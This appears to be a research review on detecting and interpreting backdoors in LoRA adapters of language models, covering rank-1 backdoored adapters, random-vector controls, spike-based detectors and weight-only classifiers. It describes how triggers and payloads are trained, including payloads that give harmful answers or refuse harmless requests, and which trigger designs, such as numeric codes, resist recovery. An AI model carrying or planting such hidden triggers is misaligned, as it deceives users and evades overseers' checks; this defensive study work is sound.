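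Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured how often people see a pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron or a random direction. They computed one activation for each of about 625,000 sentences, using the last layer of the language model BERT. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The samples were small, between 25 and 33 sets of each kind, but the gap between 82% and 14% is too large to be due to chance. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported the same effect for images of handwritten digits.

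The patterns also depended on the corpus. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four corpora. They recommend checking any description on more than one corpus, which would also be useful for the adapters of Ward and colleagues.

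These results weaken the comparison with neurons. If random directions seem as meaningful as neurons, an adapter's read vector can seem just as meaningful without having learned anything. The parallel isn't exact, because the "neurons" in the BERT experiment are coordinates of a layer's output, while those Ward and colleagues used are units inside an MLP. Their finding that adapters and neurons respond to different kinds of text is harder to dismiss, because they used the same corpus for both, but random directions might also differ from neurons in this way.

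The rise from 22% to 62% also needs a random baseline. Even 448 random read vectors, spread over every layer, would carry a lot of information about the text, and a sparse autoencoder might recover clear features from them. Training an autoencoder on the same model with untrained read vectors would show how much of the 62% comes from the adapters' training.

Testing on held-out text reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze the read directions of sparse autoencoders at random values, training only the thresholds and write directions on activations from Gemma-2-2B. About 30% of the resulting features still scored above 0.7 in a detection test where guessing gives 0.5. Features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder averaged 0.90. A description that scores 0.7 on unseen text is therefore weak evidence of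 a learned detector, while a score well above 0.9 is much better evidence.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 16 random vectors against a stricter criterion, whether the activating text contains one particular word. They used the same process as for their read vectors, and none of the generated texts contained a target word. This is compatible with the 82% found in BERT, because almost any direction produces text with some pattern but is very unlikely to produce a pattern that someone wrote down in advance. For a backdoor with a known trigger, finding that trigger in the text is therefore much more convincing than a plausible description. For an emergently misaligned adapter, there may be no known condition to check against, so the description has to be judged without this test.

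### Three claims and the control for each

People who say that a read vector "encodes the trigger" could mean that it is readable, that training moved it away from its random initialization, or that it makes the behaviour selective. Each of these can be true without the others.

To test whether a is readable, one can put it through the full procedure along with random vectors and the untrained a from the same run, without telling the describer or the judge which is which. If a is no more readable than a random vector, it has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than 99 of them. The untrained a is included because the trained a may still contain most of it. If both get the same description, training didn't put that pattern there. An adapter's good performance doesn't show that training put anything in a either, since Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth got useful adapters by training B while keeping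 A fixed.

For the second claim, the cosine between a read vector and its starting value can be misleading. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead searched 10 million short passages for the activation most closely aligned with each read vector. The highest cosine averaged 0.275 for adapters with word triggers and 0.065 for random vectors. It averaged 0.219 for adapters triggered by a three-digit code, so those read vectors were clearly not random, even though none of the generated texts named a code.

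The right random baseline depends on how many candidates the search covers. In 5,120 dimensions a typical random cosine is about 0.014, but the highest one in this search was 0.065. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (K, 2026) compared directions in adapters' outputs with 16,384 feature directions of the base model. The best match had an average cosine of about 0.071, which the paper describes as slightly above a random value of roughly zero. Zero is correct for a single random pair, but the best of 16,384 random directions in that space would reach about 0.067, so there is almost no effect.

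Uniformly random vectors are also too easy a comparison. Training changes the read vector a only by adding and subtracting activations, so nearly any training will bring it closer to activations in general. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), a study of how small perturbations in different directions affect models, proposes a stricter baseline, the difference between two random vectors drawn to match the covariance of real activations. If the read vector also outperforms these differences, it reflects more than where activations usually lie.

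The read vector might still respond to something common to all fine-tuning of that model, as most of the raw signal was in Khilar's weight scans. The control for this is a mismatched adapter with the same base model, insertion site and training recipe but a different trigger. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues checked their texts against another adapter's target, at most 2% matched. For word triggers, 20% of the texts generated from a read vector named the adapter's own payload, while 0% named another adapter's payload. The read vectors had therefore picked up part of what the adapter writes, which someone describing the activating text could mistake for the trigger.

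The third claim is causal, so activating text alone can't establish it. A vector may line up with the trigger even if later layers don't use the change it produces. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that decoding something from a model doesn't establish that later layers use it. Paulo and colleagues found that features whose activating text was hard to describe tended to have effects on the output that were slightly easier to describe, so a good description of a feature's inputs doesn't tell you its effects.

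Removing an adapter doesn't show what its read vector responds to. Masiak and colleagues treat each latent of their adapters, which is one row of A with its column of B, as a condition paired with a steering direction. They test whether a set of latents is necessary by setting it to zero, and whether it is sufficient by setting all the others to zero. These tests can locate a backdoor among thousands of latents, but they disable the read and write vectors together, and a model with only one rank-1 adapter will always lose its backdoor when that adapter is removed.

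To isolate the role of a, one has to keep b and change only the number that multiplies it. In the simplest version, a·x is replaced at every token by its mean over clean text, which turns the adapter into a constant steering vector. The opposite test uses clean prompts and sets a·x at one token to the value that the trigger would have produced. A third test swaps in the read vector of another backdoored adapter from the same site, rescaled and shifted so that its values have the same mean and spread. The outcomes should differ according to where the selection happens:

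| Change to the adapter, with b kept | If a·x selects the behaviour | If the rest of the model selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts, a·x held at its clean mean | The payload disappears | The payload still appears |
| Clean prompts, a·x set to its triggered value | The payload appears | The payload stays absent |
| Read vector swapped for another adapter's | The payload follows the other adapter's trigger | The payload stays with the original trigger |

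The first test isn't enough to reach a conclusion. If the payload disappears, the adapter may have needed a stronger push than the clean mean provides, and the rest of the model may still help decide when that push works. The second test checks for this. If the payload appears on clean prompts, the value of a·x was enough to produce it without the trigger. The direction of the adapter's output can't replace these tests. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that the vectors an adapter adds at different tokens lie almost along a single line, but at rank 1 they do so by construction.

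In a model with many adapters, changing one may have no visible effect because others have the same effect. Ward and colleagues removed all 256 attention adapters at once, and the model still scored 90.0% on MATH500, against 91.0% with every adapter in place. So a negative result for one read vector doesn't rule out that the read vectors select the behaviour jointly. The tests have to cover groups of adapters as well as single ones.

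## Rank-1 backdoors whose read vector names the trigger

De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoided redundant adapters by giving each backdoored model one rank-1 adapter at one insertion site. Each model therefore has only one read vector, and their 48 models are the most direct evidence so far on whether a read vector can reveal a trigger.

### The 48 adapters

All the adapters modify the same weight matrix of Qwen3.6-27B, up_proj in the MLP of layer 42. (This is one of the model's own matrices, not the adapter's up-projection B.) The read vector has 5,120 entries and the write vector 17,408, so each backdoor consists of only 22,528 trained numbers.

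In 32 of the adapters, the trigger is a common word and the payload is three words from an unrelated field. After "Norway", for example, the model continues with "rage, hate, destroy". Each trigger appeared in training sentences from its own field, among related words. The training data had four clean examples for every triggered one. A third of the clean examples contained other adapters' triggers, and the rest were ordinary sentences.

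The other 16 adapters are triggered by a three-digit code at the end of a sentence, such as "authenticate with your SEP code 864". The payload is a short list of phrases on one topic. Most of the codes and topics come from a benchmark that Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. A code has no domain of its own, so De Schamphelaere and colleagues varied the sentences around it instead, using 224 different frames. The contrast examples, which the model had to continue as the base model would, contained the other adapters' codes, random codes and near-misses with one wrong digit. De Schamphelaere and colleagues replaced one of the original codes, 988, with 627 because 988 never became a reliable trigger in three training runs.

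The finished backdoors are selective:

| Trigger | Test prompts | Payload appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Word | With the trigger | 97.7% (125 of 128) |
| Word | Control sentences | 2.0% (38 of 1,920) |
| Code | With the right code | 95.3% (183 of 192) |
| Code | One digit wrong | 4.5% (26 of 576) |
| Code | Another adapter's code | 0.1% (3 of 2,880) |
| Code | Random code | 0% (0 of 576) |

For half of the word adapters, the test sentences also helped select the checkpoint, which could inflate the firing rate. The other half, tested on separate sentences, still fired on 61 of 64. The choice of checkpoint depended only on the model's behaviour, so it did not favour adapters with readable read vectors.

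### A language model that writes activating text

To interpret the vectors, De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a second language model, the reader, which takes a direction as input and writes text that should strongly activate that direction. The reader starts as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. They input a direction by adding it to the reader's activations at a placeholder token, near the start of the network.

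In the first of two training stages, the reader learned from 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. Half of the directions were activations from ordinary web text, each paired with the text that had produced it. The other half were feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, paired with the passages that activated each feature most.

In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the reader wrote a text for a direction and the original model processed that text. The reward was the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's layer 42 activations over the last 16 tokens, minus a small penalty for length. No one had to label the directions, and anyone can check a text by running it through the original model.

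The reader's training data included no vectors from LoRA adapters. The reader generated 16 texts for each read and write vector, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues cut each text to 32 tokens. They then counted how many texts contained the trigger, for read vectors, or a payload word, for write vectors.

They compared the reader with a search of 10 million web passages, which kept the 16 whose activations had the highest cosine similarity with the vector. These passages were also 32 tokens long. The search took 49,200 GPU-seconds for all the vectors together, while the reader took about one GPU-second per vector.

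### What the read and write vectors yielded

| Vector | Target | Reader | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, word triggers | Trigger | 69% | 49% |
| Read, code triggers | Code | 0% | 5% |
| Write, word triggers | Payload | 85% | 2% |
| Write, code triggers | Payload | 21% | 2% |

The reader's 69% and the full corpus search's 49% come from different sets of adapters. The search covered only the first 16 word adapters, where the reader named the trigger in 155 of 256 texts, or 61%. The reader's lead on read vectors is therefore about 12 percentage points, not 20.

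The corpus result is in one way more convincing than the reader's, because a language model wrote the reader's texts and might have added its own associations, while the corpus passages are ordinary web text ranked by cosine alone. For 9 of the 16 adapters, the top-ranked passage contained the trigger. The standard interpretability method, with no specially trained reader, would therefore have found many of these triggers. It also improved as the corpus grew, from 38% with 1.25 million passages to 49% with 10 million.

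The corpus search found almost nothing for write vectors, even with a larger corpus. The way training builds the two vectors would explain this. The read vector is a random start plus a sum of activations, so some natural text should produce activations that point along it. The write vector is a sum of gradients, which point towards output changes that lower the loss, and there may be no text whose activations point that way. Consistent with this, the best passage for a word adapter's write vector had an average cosine of 0.088, much closer to the 0.065 for random directions than to the 0.275 for read vectors.

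This makes the reader's 85% on write vectors puzzling, because its texts had a cosine of only 0.066 with those vectors. The texts named the payload without activating the direction, so something other than alignment must explain the result. Perhaps the reader, as a copy of the same model, tends to write about the payload when the write vector is added to its own activations. A high naming rate therefore doesn't prove that the text activates the vector. For the read vectors of word adapters, the best of the 16 texts had an average cosine of 0.232, so those texts did activate the direction, though less strongly than the best corpus passages.

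The results also varied widely between adapters around the 69% average. Every text contained the trigger for 16 of the 32 word adapters, at least half did for 22, and at least one did for 28. No text contained it for the other four. The table shows some of the extremes.

| Trigger | Fired on trigger prompts | Fired on controls | Read texts with the trigger | Write texts with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
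| lighthouse | 4 of 4 | 0 of 60 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Norway | 4 of 4 | 0 of 60 | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| meadow | 3 of 4 | 3 of 60 | 13 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| cider | 4 of 4 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| lantern | 4 of 4 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| sparrow | 4 of 4 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| thicket | 4 of 4 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| satchel | 4 of 4 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

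How well a backdoor works is evidently a poor predictor of how readable its read vector is. "Sparrow" is as reliable and selective a trigger as "lighthouse", but only the read vector for "lighthouse" reveals the trigger.

### Finding the trigger without knowing it

The 69% is an upper bound because it counts only the better sign of each read vector. Pooling both signs gives 35%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues get 43% when they choose the sign whose texts name the payload more often, which someone who had seen the model misbehave could also do.

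Someone investigating an unknown adapter would have 32 texts, 16 for each sign. If all 16 texts for one sign contain "lighthouse", the investigator would notice the word, and prompting the model with it would confirm the suspicion. Not knowing the sign would then only mean reading 16 extra texts. But "cider" appears in only one text, so the investigator would have no reason to pick it over the other words. The number of adapters whose trigger appeared in at least half the texts (22) is therefore a better guide to practical success than the number whose trigger appeared at least once (28).

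The read-vector texts also name the payload 20% of the time for word adapters and 12% of the time for codes. For example, one text for the "lighthouse" read vector describes "eruptions of lava from the lighthouse", and that adapter's payload is "volcano, eruption, lava".

A likely reason is that the payload has several words. When the model learns to write "hate" after "rage", the adapter is also active at "rage", so the activation of a payload word enters the sum that forms the read vector. The contrast examples don't remove that activation because they don't contain the payload.

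### The sentences around the trigger

In an earlier run, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 16 word adapters with the same sentence frame for every trigger. The read vectors mostly encoded the payload. For "lighthouse", the reader wrote about volcanoes. They recovered the trigger for only 5 of the 16 adapters, compared with 22 of 32 after they gave each trigger sentences from its own domain. Both runs used the same rank and kind of trigger, so the wording of the training data can affect whether a rank-1 read vector reveals its trigger.

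The new sentences may have helped by making the read vector respond to the trigger's topic rather than to the trigger itself. If "lighthouse" always appears among words about the sea, the vector can respond to the sea in general, and a reader asked for seaside text will often mention a lighthouse. The contrast examples here are other triggers and ordinary sentences, which would do little to prevent this. Separating the word from its topic would require sentences about the sea that don't contain the trigger. If the adapter activation stays low on those, the vector detects the word itself.

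All 48 adapters had contrast examples, so the experiment can't show whether they are necessary.

### Unread vectors are not random

Training clearly changed the read vectors of "thicket" and "satchel", although none of their texts contained the trigger and nothing in the reader's output identifies it. Both are among the 16 word adapters in the full corpus search, and the best passage for each of the 16 had a cosine of at least 0.239. The highest value for any of the random directions was 0.075.

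De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the reader on sparse autoencoder features that weren't in its training data, and in eight attempts it failed to activate about 11% of them, mostly rare ones. The reader was also trained on activations from the end of layer 42, but up_proj reads them in the middle of the layer, after a normalization step. A direction that is interpretable at one point may be somewhat distorted at the other.

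De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not compare the trained read vectors with their initial values, so we don't know how far training turned them. This does little to weaken the claim that training put the trigger in the read vectors. If the vectors started out random, as is usual, they would have been like the 16 random directions, none of which produced a target word.

Training may not have rotated the read vectors far from their random initial directions. Suppose a trained vector has a cosine of 0.275 with some activation, and training changed it only by adding a component along that activation, perpendicular to the initial vector. The cosine between the trained vector and its initial value is then √(1 − 0.275²), or about 0.96.

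### The base model's gate also selects

The adapter activation a·x is not the only thing that determines how strongly these adapters act. The MLP in this model has a gate, a second set of numbers that it computes from the same activation x and multiplies, entry by entry, with the output of up_proj. The result then passes through the MLP's last matrix, W_down, into the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. The adapter therefore changes the residual stream by

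(a·x) W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b),

where σ(W_gate x) is the gate and ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry.

If the gate is near zero at the entries where b is large, the adapter has little effect however large a·x is. The gate also changes the direction of the write. Without a gate, the absolute cosine between the actual change and the ungated direction W_down b would be 1, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured an average of 0.63 at trigger tokens. They nonetheless describe the input as setting only the size of the write.

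The gradient for the write vector b contains the gate as a factor, so at triggered tokens the largest updates tend to go to entries where the gate is open. If the adapter also affects clean prompts, the contrast examples reduce the entries where the gate is open on those prompts. The write vector can therefore come to favour the parts of the MLP that the base model already activates on the trigger. Some of the selection condition would then be in b and the base model's weights, so the read vector a would not need to detect the trigger perfectly.

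This might explain how "lantern" and "sparrow" can be selective without a readable read vector, though a detector that the reader fails to decode would look the same. Changing a·x while keeping b fixed would help distinguish these explanations. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report which prompts produced the payload, but the final output reflects the combined effect of the read vector, the gate and all later layers.

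### Why the codes stayed hidden

For the code adapters, none of 512 texts contained the right code, even counting both signs. However, about 24% contained some number, and many were about equations, sums or running totals. The reader seems to have recovered the vector's connection to numbers but not the specific number.

The corpus search did slightly better, at 5%, or about 13 of 256 passages. But one of the 16 codes is 911, which is common in American text, and the adapter for that code could alone account for nearly all the matches.

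These read vectors may still contain the code. Their best corpus passages had cosines between 0.162 and 0.285, all far above the random range. The adapters also fired on 4.5% of codes with one wrong digit and on none of the random codes, as expected if their response grows with the number of correct digits. The reader is also worse at this kind of feature, failing on 40% of sparse-autoencoder features for digits in a particular format, compared with 12% of all features in the same test.

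A near miss is also less useful when the trigger is a code rather than a word. A text about ships and rocky coasts is likely to mention a lighthouse eventually, but a text full of numbers will contain 864 only by luck. If the model splits the code into single digits, as Qwen models generally do, the last digit's activation must also combine information about the two digits before it. The read vector may detect that combination well without corresponding to any topic a reader could write about.

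A much simpler test would be to put each of the 1,000 possible codes into the same sentence, run the base model as far as layer 42, and rank the codes by a·x. If the right code came first or last, the read vector would contain the code in usable form. A real investigator might not know that the trigger is a three-digit code, which this test requires, but it would settle whether the read vector contains the code.

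The comparison between words and codes is also confounded. Only 21% of texts from the code adapters' write vectors named the payload, compared with 85% for the word adapters, even though the code adapters' payloads are ordinary topics. Including texts on the payload's topic raises these figures to 31% and 90%. Something besides the digits must make the code adapters harder to read. The two groups also differ in their payloads, contrast examples and variety of training sentences, so the gap between 69% and 0% can't be due to trigger type alone.

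### Other attempts to read triggers from weights

Goel and colleagues had already failed to recover the trigger codes by a different method. They fine-tuned 4,760 models. Each refers to a hidden topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt begins with the right three-digit code. Every model has rank-1 adapters on all its linear layers except the embedding layers. The adapters had the usual starting values. The contrast examples included prompts with wrong codes and prompts with no code.

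Goel and colleagues then trained one more adapter, of rank 16, that can be added to any of these models to make it answer a question about its own fine-tuning. When asked for the hidden topic, 100 models not used in this training scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.21 and 1.12 without the extra adapter. But when they retrained the extra adapter to report the code, it got 0 of 100 right for each of five base models. Random guessing would get about one in 1,000 right, so this was no better than chance.

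They suggest that reporting the code is harder than reporting the topic, though they say this explanation is partly speculation. The model only has to produce a variant of the hidden behaviour to report the topic, but to report the code it has to work backwards from a detector to the input that activates it. They compare this to finding an input that passes a check of its cryptographic hash against a stored value.

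Another of their results supports the first half of this explanation. The extra adapter still reported the topic well, with scores of 4.66 and 4.58, when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in its training, so reporting the topic evidently didn't depend on recognizing the trigger.

The comparison with a hash is less convincing for a rank-1 adapter because a·x is a linear function of the activation and can rise gradually as the input gets closer to the trigger, whereas a hash's output doesn't show whether a guess is close. De Schamphelaere and colleagues recovered most of their word triggers because text on the right subject already activates the read vector. And with only 1,000 codes, one could find even a hash's input by trying them all. The failure is better evidence that codes are hard to put into words than that the weights don't contain them.

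The two studies also differ in where the backdoor is. A Qwen3-8B model from Goel and colleagues has 252 read vectors, and the selection condition may be spread over many of them, so their failure is weak evidence about what a single read vector can encode.

Later work on this benchmark has focused on the hidden topic. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) averaged the weights of fine-tuned models to get more training examples for the extra adapter. This improved its reports of the topic, especially for models whose adapters had a different rank from those in training. The paper did not test whether the extra adapter could report the code on this benchmark.

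*LoRAcles* (2026), a workshop paper by De Schamphelaere and three others, describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. The largest training sets contained 100,000 adapters, each fine-tuned on a few documents. The paper reports that these models, called LoRAcles, are the first tool with non-trivial performance at verbalizing semantic triggers, which are defined by meaning. It also reports that LoRAcles hallucinate and reveal only the most prominent changes in a model.

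According to the model card for a later version, *LoRAcle*, the reader receives separate read and write directions for each layer. The read directions of an adapter are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀBᵀBA. This matrix depends only on the product BA, so using it avoids the ambiguity of individual rows of A at higher ranks. At rank 1, the only read direction is that of the read vector a.

On 181 fine-tuned models unseen in training, this LoRAcle's loss on the right answers was 1.80 when it received the model's own directions and 2.68 when it received another model's, so it extracts information from the weights. But it receives the read and write directions together, so its success doesn't show that the read side contains the trigger. It also tends to get the subject of the fine-tuning right but attach the wrong name to a fact, which would matter a lot if the trigger were one exact word. Khilar's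 token scores recovered exact trigger tokens, but from full fine-tunes.

In an earlier experiment at layer 40, with an older version of the reader, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a single rank-16 adapter on 17 backdoors at once. Only seven of the backdoors worked. The reader recovered the triggers of four of those seven, and the payloads of two, from the adapter's main directions.

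## Backdoored adapters of higher rank: trigger signals in the down-projection

Above rank 1, a single row of A has no fixed meaning, but the bottleneck as a whole may still respond to a trigger. *LoRAScan* tests this on 75 backdoored adapters by looking for tokens at which Ax is unusually large.

### Measuring spikes

For one prompt and one insertion site, let M be the largest magnitude of Ax at any token of the prompt, and let m be the average magnitude over all its tokens. The spike statistic is

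s = M log(1 + M/m).

It is high when the bottleneck activation is large and concentrated on a few tokens.

Before anyone uses the adapter, the detector computes s at every site for 40 ordinary instructions. It keeps the 5% of sites where s has the smallest standard deviation, since a trigger should be easiest to detect where s varies little across clean prompts. For each new prompt, it converts the values of s at these sites into standard deviations from the clean mean and averages them. It rejects the prompt if this average is far above the usual range for clean prompts. The detector needs no examples of triggers or payloads.

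The 75 adapters follow the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), with one for each combination of five base models, three payloads and five ways of inserting a trigger. The triggers are the made-up word "BadMagic" and the phrases "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", alone or together. The payload is an answer to a harmful request, a refusal of a harmless one, or negative sentiment. The training data included contrast examples. For the harmful-answer payload, Li and colleagues used 400 harmful instructions that contained the trigger and had harmful answers, and 400 that lacked the trigger and had safe answers.

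The detector rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. *LoRAScan* also compares signals from the two sides of the adapter and different choices of sites:

| Sites | Triggered prompts rejected, down-projection signal | Triggered prompts rejected, up-projection signal |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% that vary least | 98.49% | 92.26% |
| A random 5% | 54.94% | 47.56% |
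| First layer | 48.22% | 40.44% |
| Last layer | 12.36% | 12.46% |
| All sites | 81.24% | 75.22% |

The choice of sites matters much more than the choice between A and B. The detector ranks sites by the standard deviation of s without dividing by its mean, so it also favours sites where Ax is generally small.

The spikes are moderate. The median ratio of s on triggered prompts to s on clean prompts was 1.78, so the peak is only about one and a half times as high if the average magnitude m stays the same. The detector works well because it combines several sites where values on clean prompts vary little, which makes even a moderate rise noticeable.

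### Would an untrained A spike too?

These results don't establish that training put the trigger into A, because *LoRAScan* doesn't compare the trained A with an untrained one. A random A can also spike on unusual tokens. At rank 8, for example, a random A typically multiplies the length of its input x by a fixed factor, give or take about 25%, so a token with an exceptionally long activation would produce a spike whatever A had learned. These models normalize most of the activations that enter an adapter, which evens out their lengths, but not those that enter the last matrix of each attention block and each MLP.

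The triggers are also unusual as text. ONION, a filter that doesn't use the model's internals and only detects words that make a sentence less fluent, rejected 72.10% of the same triggered prompts and passed 94.39% of the clean ones.

Still, odd words can't be the whole explanation, because two of the five ways of inserting triggers use only a phrase made of ordinary words. The test prompts are evenly divided among the five, so the detector rejected at least 92% of the prompts for each, even if all its misses came from one. The separation formula for isotropic noise also implies that a random A of rank 8 in a layer of width 4,096 keeps only about 4% of the separation between triggered and clean inputs.

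An untrained A could also pick up a signal that other adapters created. Once an early adapter responds to the trigger, it changes the activations that reach later sites, and a random projection there might spike. The best control would therefore leave the backdoored model unchanged and use a fresh random matrix only to calculate s. If detection became much worse, the trained A must have contributed. It would also be useful to run the same triggered prompts through adapters without a backdoor.

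The 6-point advantage of A over B is not evidence that A contains the backdoor's selection condition. The up-projection B receives only Ax, so it can't add information about the prompt, but it can lose some if part of the spike lies in bottleneck directions that B barely uses. That part of the spike would help the detector but would have little to do with producing the payload.

The gap does help with estimating the rank of the adapters, which *LoRAScan* doesn't state. Li and colleagues give the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but no rank. BackdoorLLM's *Backdoored Weight on Jailbreaking Task*, the model card for a larger adapter from the benchmark, doesn't list one either. Rank 8, the default in the PEFT library, is only a plausible guess.

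If the up-projection signal is the magnitude of BAx, at least some of the adapters must have a rank above 1. At rank 1, this magnitude is the length of b times the magnitude of a·x. The length of b is constant and cancels when the detector standardizes the scores at each site, so monitoring all sites would give the same result for A and B. The results were 81.24% for A and 75.22% for B. These adapters are therefore at best indirect evidence about rank 1.

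### Rows that act as conditions

TopKLoRA, the design of Masiak and colleagues, gives individual rows of A a fixed role even at high rank. At each token it computes Ax, sets the negative entries to zero, keeps only the k largest of the rest and passes these to B. In their Gemma-2-2B adapters, A has 64 rows and k is 8. If S is the set of rows that remain, the adapter's output is proportional to

Σ (Aᵢ·x) bᵢ, summed over the rows i in S,

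where Aᵢ is a row of A and bᵢ the matching column of B. This is why each row can act as a condition paired with its own steering direction. Unlike the read vector of an ordinary rank-1 adapter, a row can be completely inactive.

The training data consisted of 10,000 instructions with a harmless tag, 500 of which appeared a second time with the trigger tag and the payload. Each triggered example differed from its harmless version only in the tag and the answer, so these rows had a clean contrast to learn from.

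To locate the backdoor, Masiak and colleagues scored every latent (a row with its column) by how much it accounted for the difference in the model's output between a triggered prompt and its clean counterpart. They then tried larger and larger sets of the top-scoring latents until a set met their criteria for being necessary and sufficient for the payload on 1,000 triggered prompts. They call such a set a circuit.

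They trained ordinary LoRA adapters with the same rank, sites and data for comparison. The table gives the median circuit size over five random seeds, as a share of all latents in the adapter:

| Base model | Layers with adapters | TopKLoRA | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | One | 22.3% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Nine | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | All | 3.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | One | 68.0% | 96.9% |
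| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nine | 22.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All | 9.7% | 58.3% |

In the nine-layer Gemma case, the TopKLoRA circuits contain 300 of 4,032 latents, compared with 2,800 for the ordinary adapters. The small circuits are also specific. Removing a random set of latents as large as the circuit usually left the backdoor intact in the TopKLoRA adapters for this case, but usually destroyed it in the ordinary ones.

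The 69.4% probably overstates how widely an ordinary adapter spreads its backdoor. The rows of an ordinary A are an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so a backdoor that depends on one direction in the bottleneck can still involve every row. Fu and Gao (2026) illustrate this in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* with rank-8 adapters in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They tested each backdoor with 20 suffixes, and the payload appeared on 60.4% of the prompts. Removing one of the eight bottleneck coordinates at each site reduced this only to 49.2% or 28.7%, depending on how they chose the coordinate. Removing one well-chosen output direction at each site, a mix of the coordinates, reduced it to 0.0%.

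The rows for the 300 latents in the circuit may not all detect the trigger. Masiak and colleagues did not interpret individual rows. Their payload repeats one sentence ten times, and their tests remove latents throughout the response as well as the prompt, so some of the latents may respond to the payload that the model has already written and help it continue. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found read vectors that partly encoded the payload, which suggests that this is possible.

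Rows outside the circuit may detect the trigger too, because several circuits could produce the same behaviour and the search returns only one. In another experiment, Masiak and colleagues let the triggered examples train only a few designated latents at each site. In all 11 models, they found a circuit made up entirely of designated latents. But keeping all the designated latents and removing the rest of the adapter reproduced the backdoor in only two models, so some of these latents must suppress the payload when the rest is absent.

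The search also requires knowing the trigger, because it starts from pairs of triggered and clean prompts. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger could instead collect activating text for each of the 4,032 rows. This is a lot of work, but each row would at least have a meaning of its own, and the text for a true detector should contain the tag.

### Directions that separate triggered from clean prompts

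Fu and Gao found the direction to remove by measuring how a trigger changes the adapter's output. At each site, they averaged the incoming activation over the tokens of an instruction, did the same after adding a suffix, and subtracted. If z is the average without the suffix and z′ the average with it, the resulting change in the adapter's output is proportional to

BA(z′ − z).

With 12 instructions and six suffixes, this gave 72 differences per site. They removed the direction along which these differences varied most.

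All the differences lie in the column space of B, the set of outputs that B can produce. This is true for any input because B is the last matrix, so it doesn't show where the adapter detects the trigger. Tests with harmless suffixes are more informative. When Fu and Gao replaced the triggers with polite phrases such as "thank you", the main direction of the differences had a median cosine of 0.92 with the strongest output direction of B, compared with 0.88 for real triggers. Removing the direction found with polite phrases stopped the backdoor as completely as removing the one found with real triggers.

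So the adapter uses much the same output direction for a trigger and for a polite phrase, although only the trigger produces the payload. The difference could be in how far the output moves along that direction, which way it moves, or its smaller components. The cosines don't measure any of these. Comparing the size and sign of A(z′ − z) for triggers and polite phrases would test more directly whether A is selective.

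The high cosines are also less remarkable than they seem. If the differences that enter B varied equally in all eight bottleneck directions, the main direction of the outputs would be exactly B's strongest output direction, whatever the suffixes were. Fu and Gao also average over tokens, which would dilute the kind of short spike that *LoRAScan* relies on.

### Signals in the weights alone

Some detectors calculate statistics from an adapter's weights, without running the model, and check for values typical of backdoors. This approach could in principle show whether the signal is in A or B, but the most successful methods use the product BA.

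In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices of one layer. Their triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". For each matrix, they computed five statistics of the weight update BA. Four depend on its singular values, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its independent directions. The fifth measures whether a few entries are much larger than the rest. For each of three base models, a simple classifier trained on these 20 numbers correctly classified all 100 test adapters, half of which were backdoored.

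In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) also used the product BA. The adapters have rank 16 and are attached to 196 weight matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The variation in the size of BA across these matrices was the statistic that worked best. It was higher in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the four clean ones, but the lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

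Lelle also tested the ratio of B's size to A's. The usual measure is the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The ratio scored 0.867, compared with 1.000 for the best statistic of BA. In a cohort of only six Llama adapters, the ratio also scored 1.000. Since B starts at zero, the ratio will mostly reflect how much B has grown, so even a perfect score isn't evidence about the content of A.

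The singular values of BA may likewise depend almost entirely on B. The rows of a random A are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so if A stays near-random, the singular values of BA are close to those of B times a constant. A detector that uses these singular values could work perfectly on adapters whose A had learned nothing.

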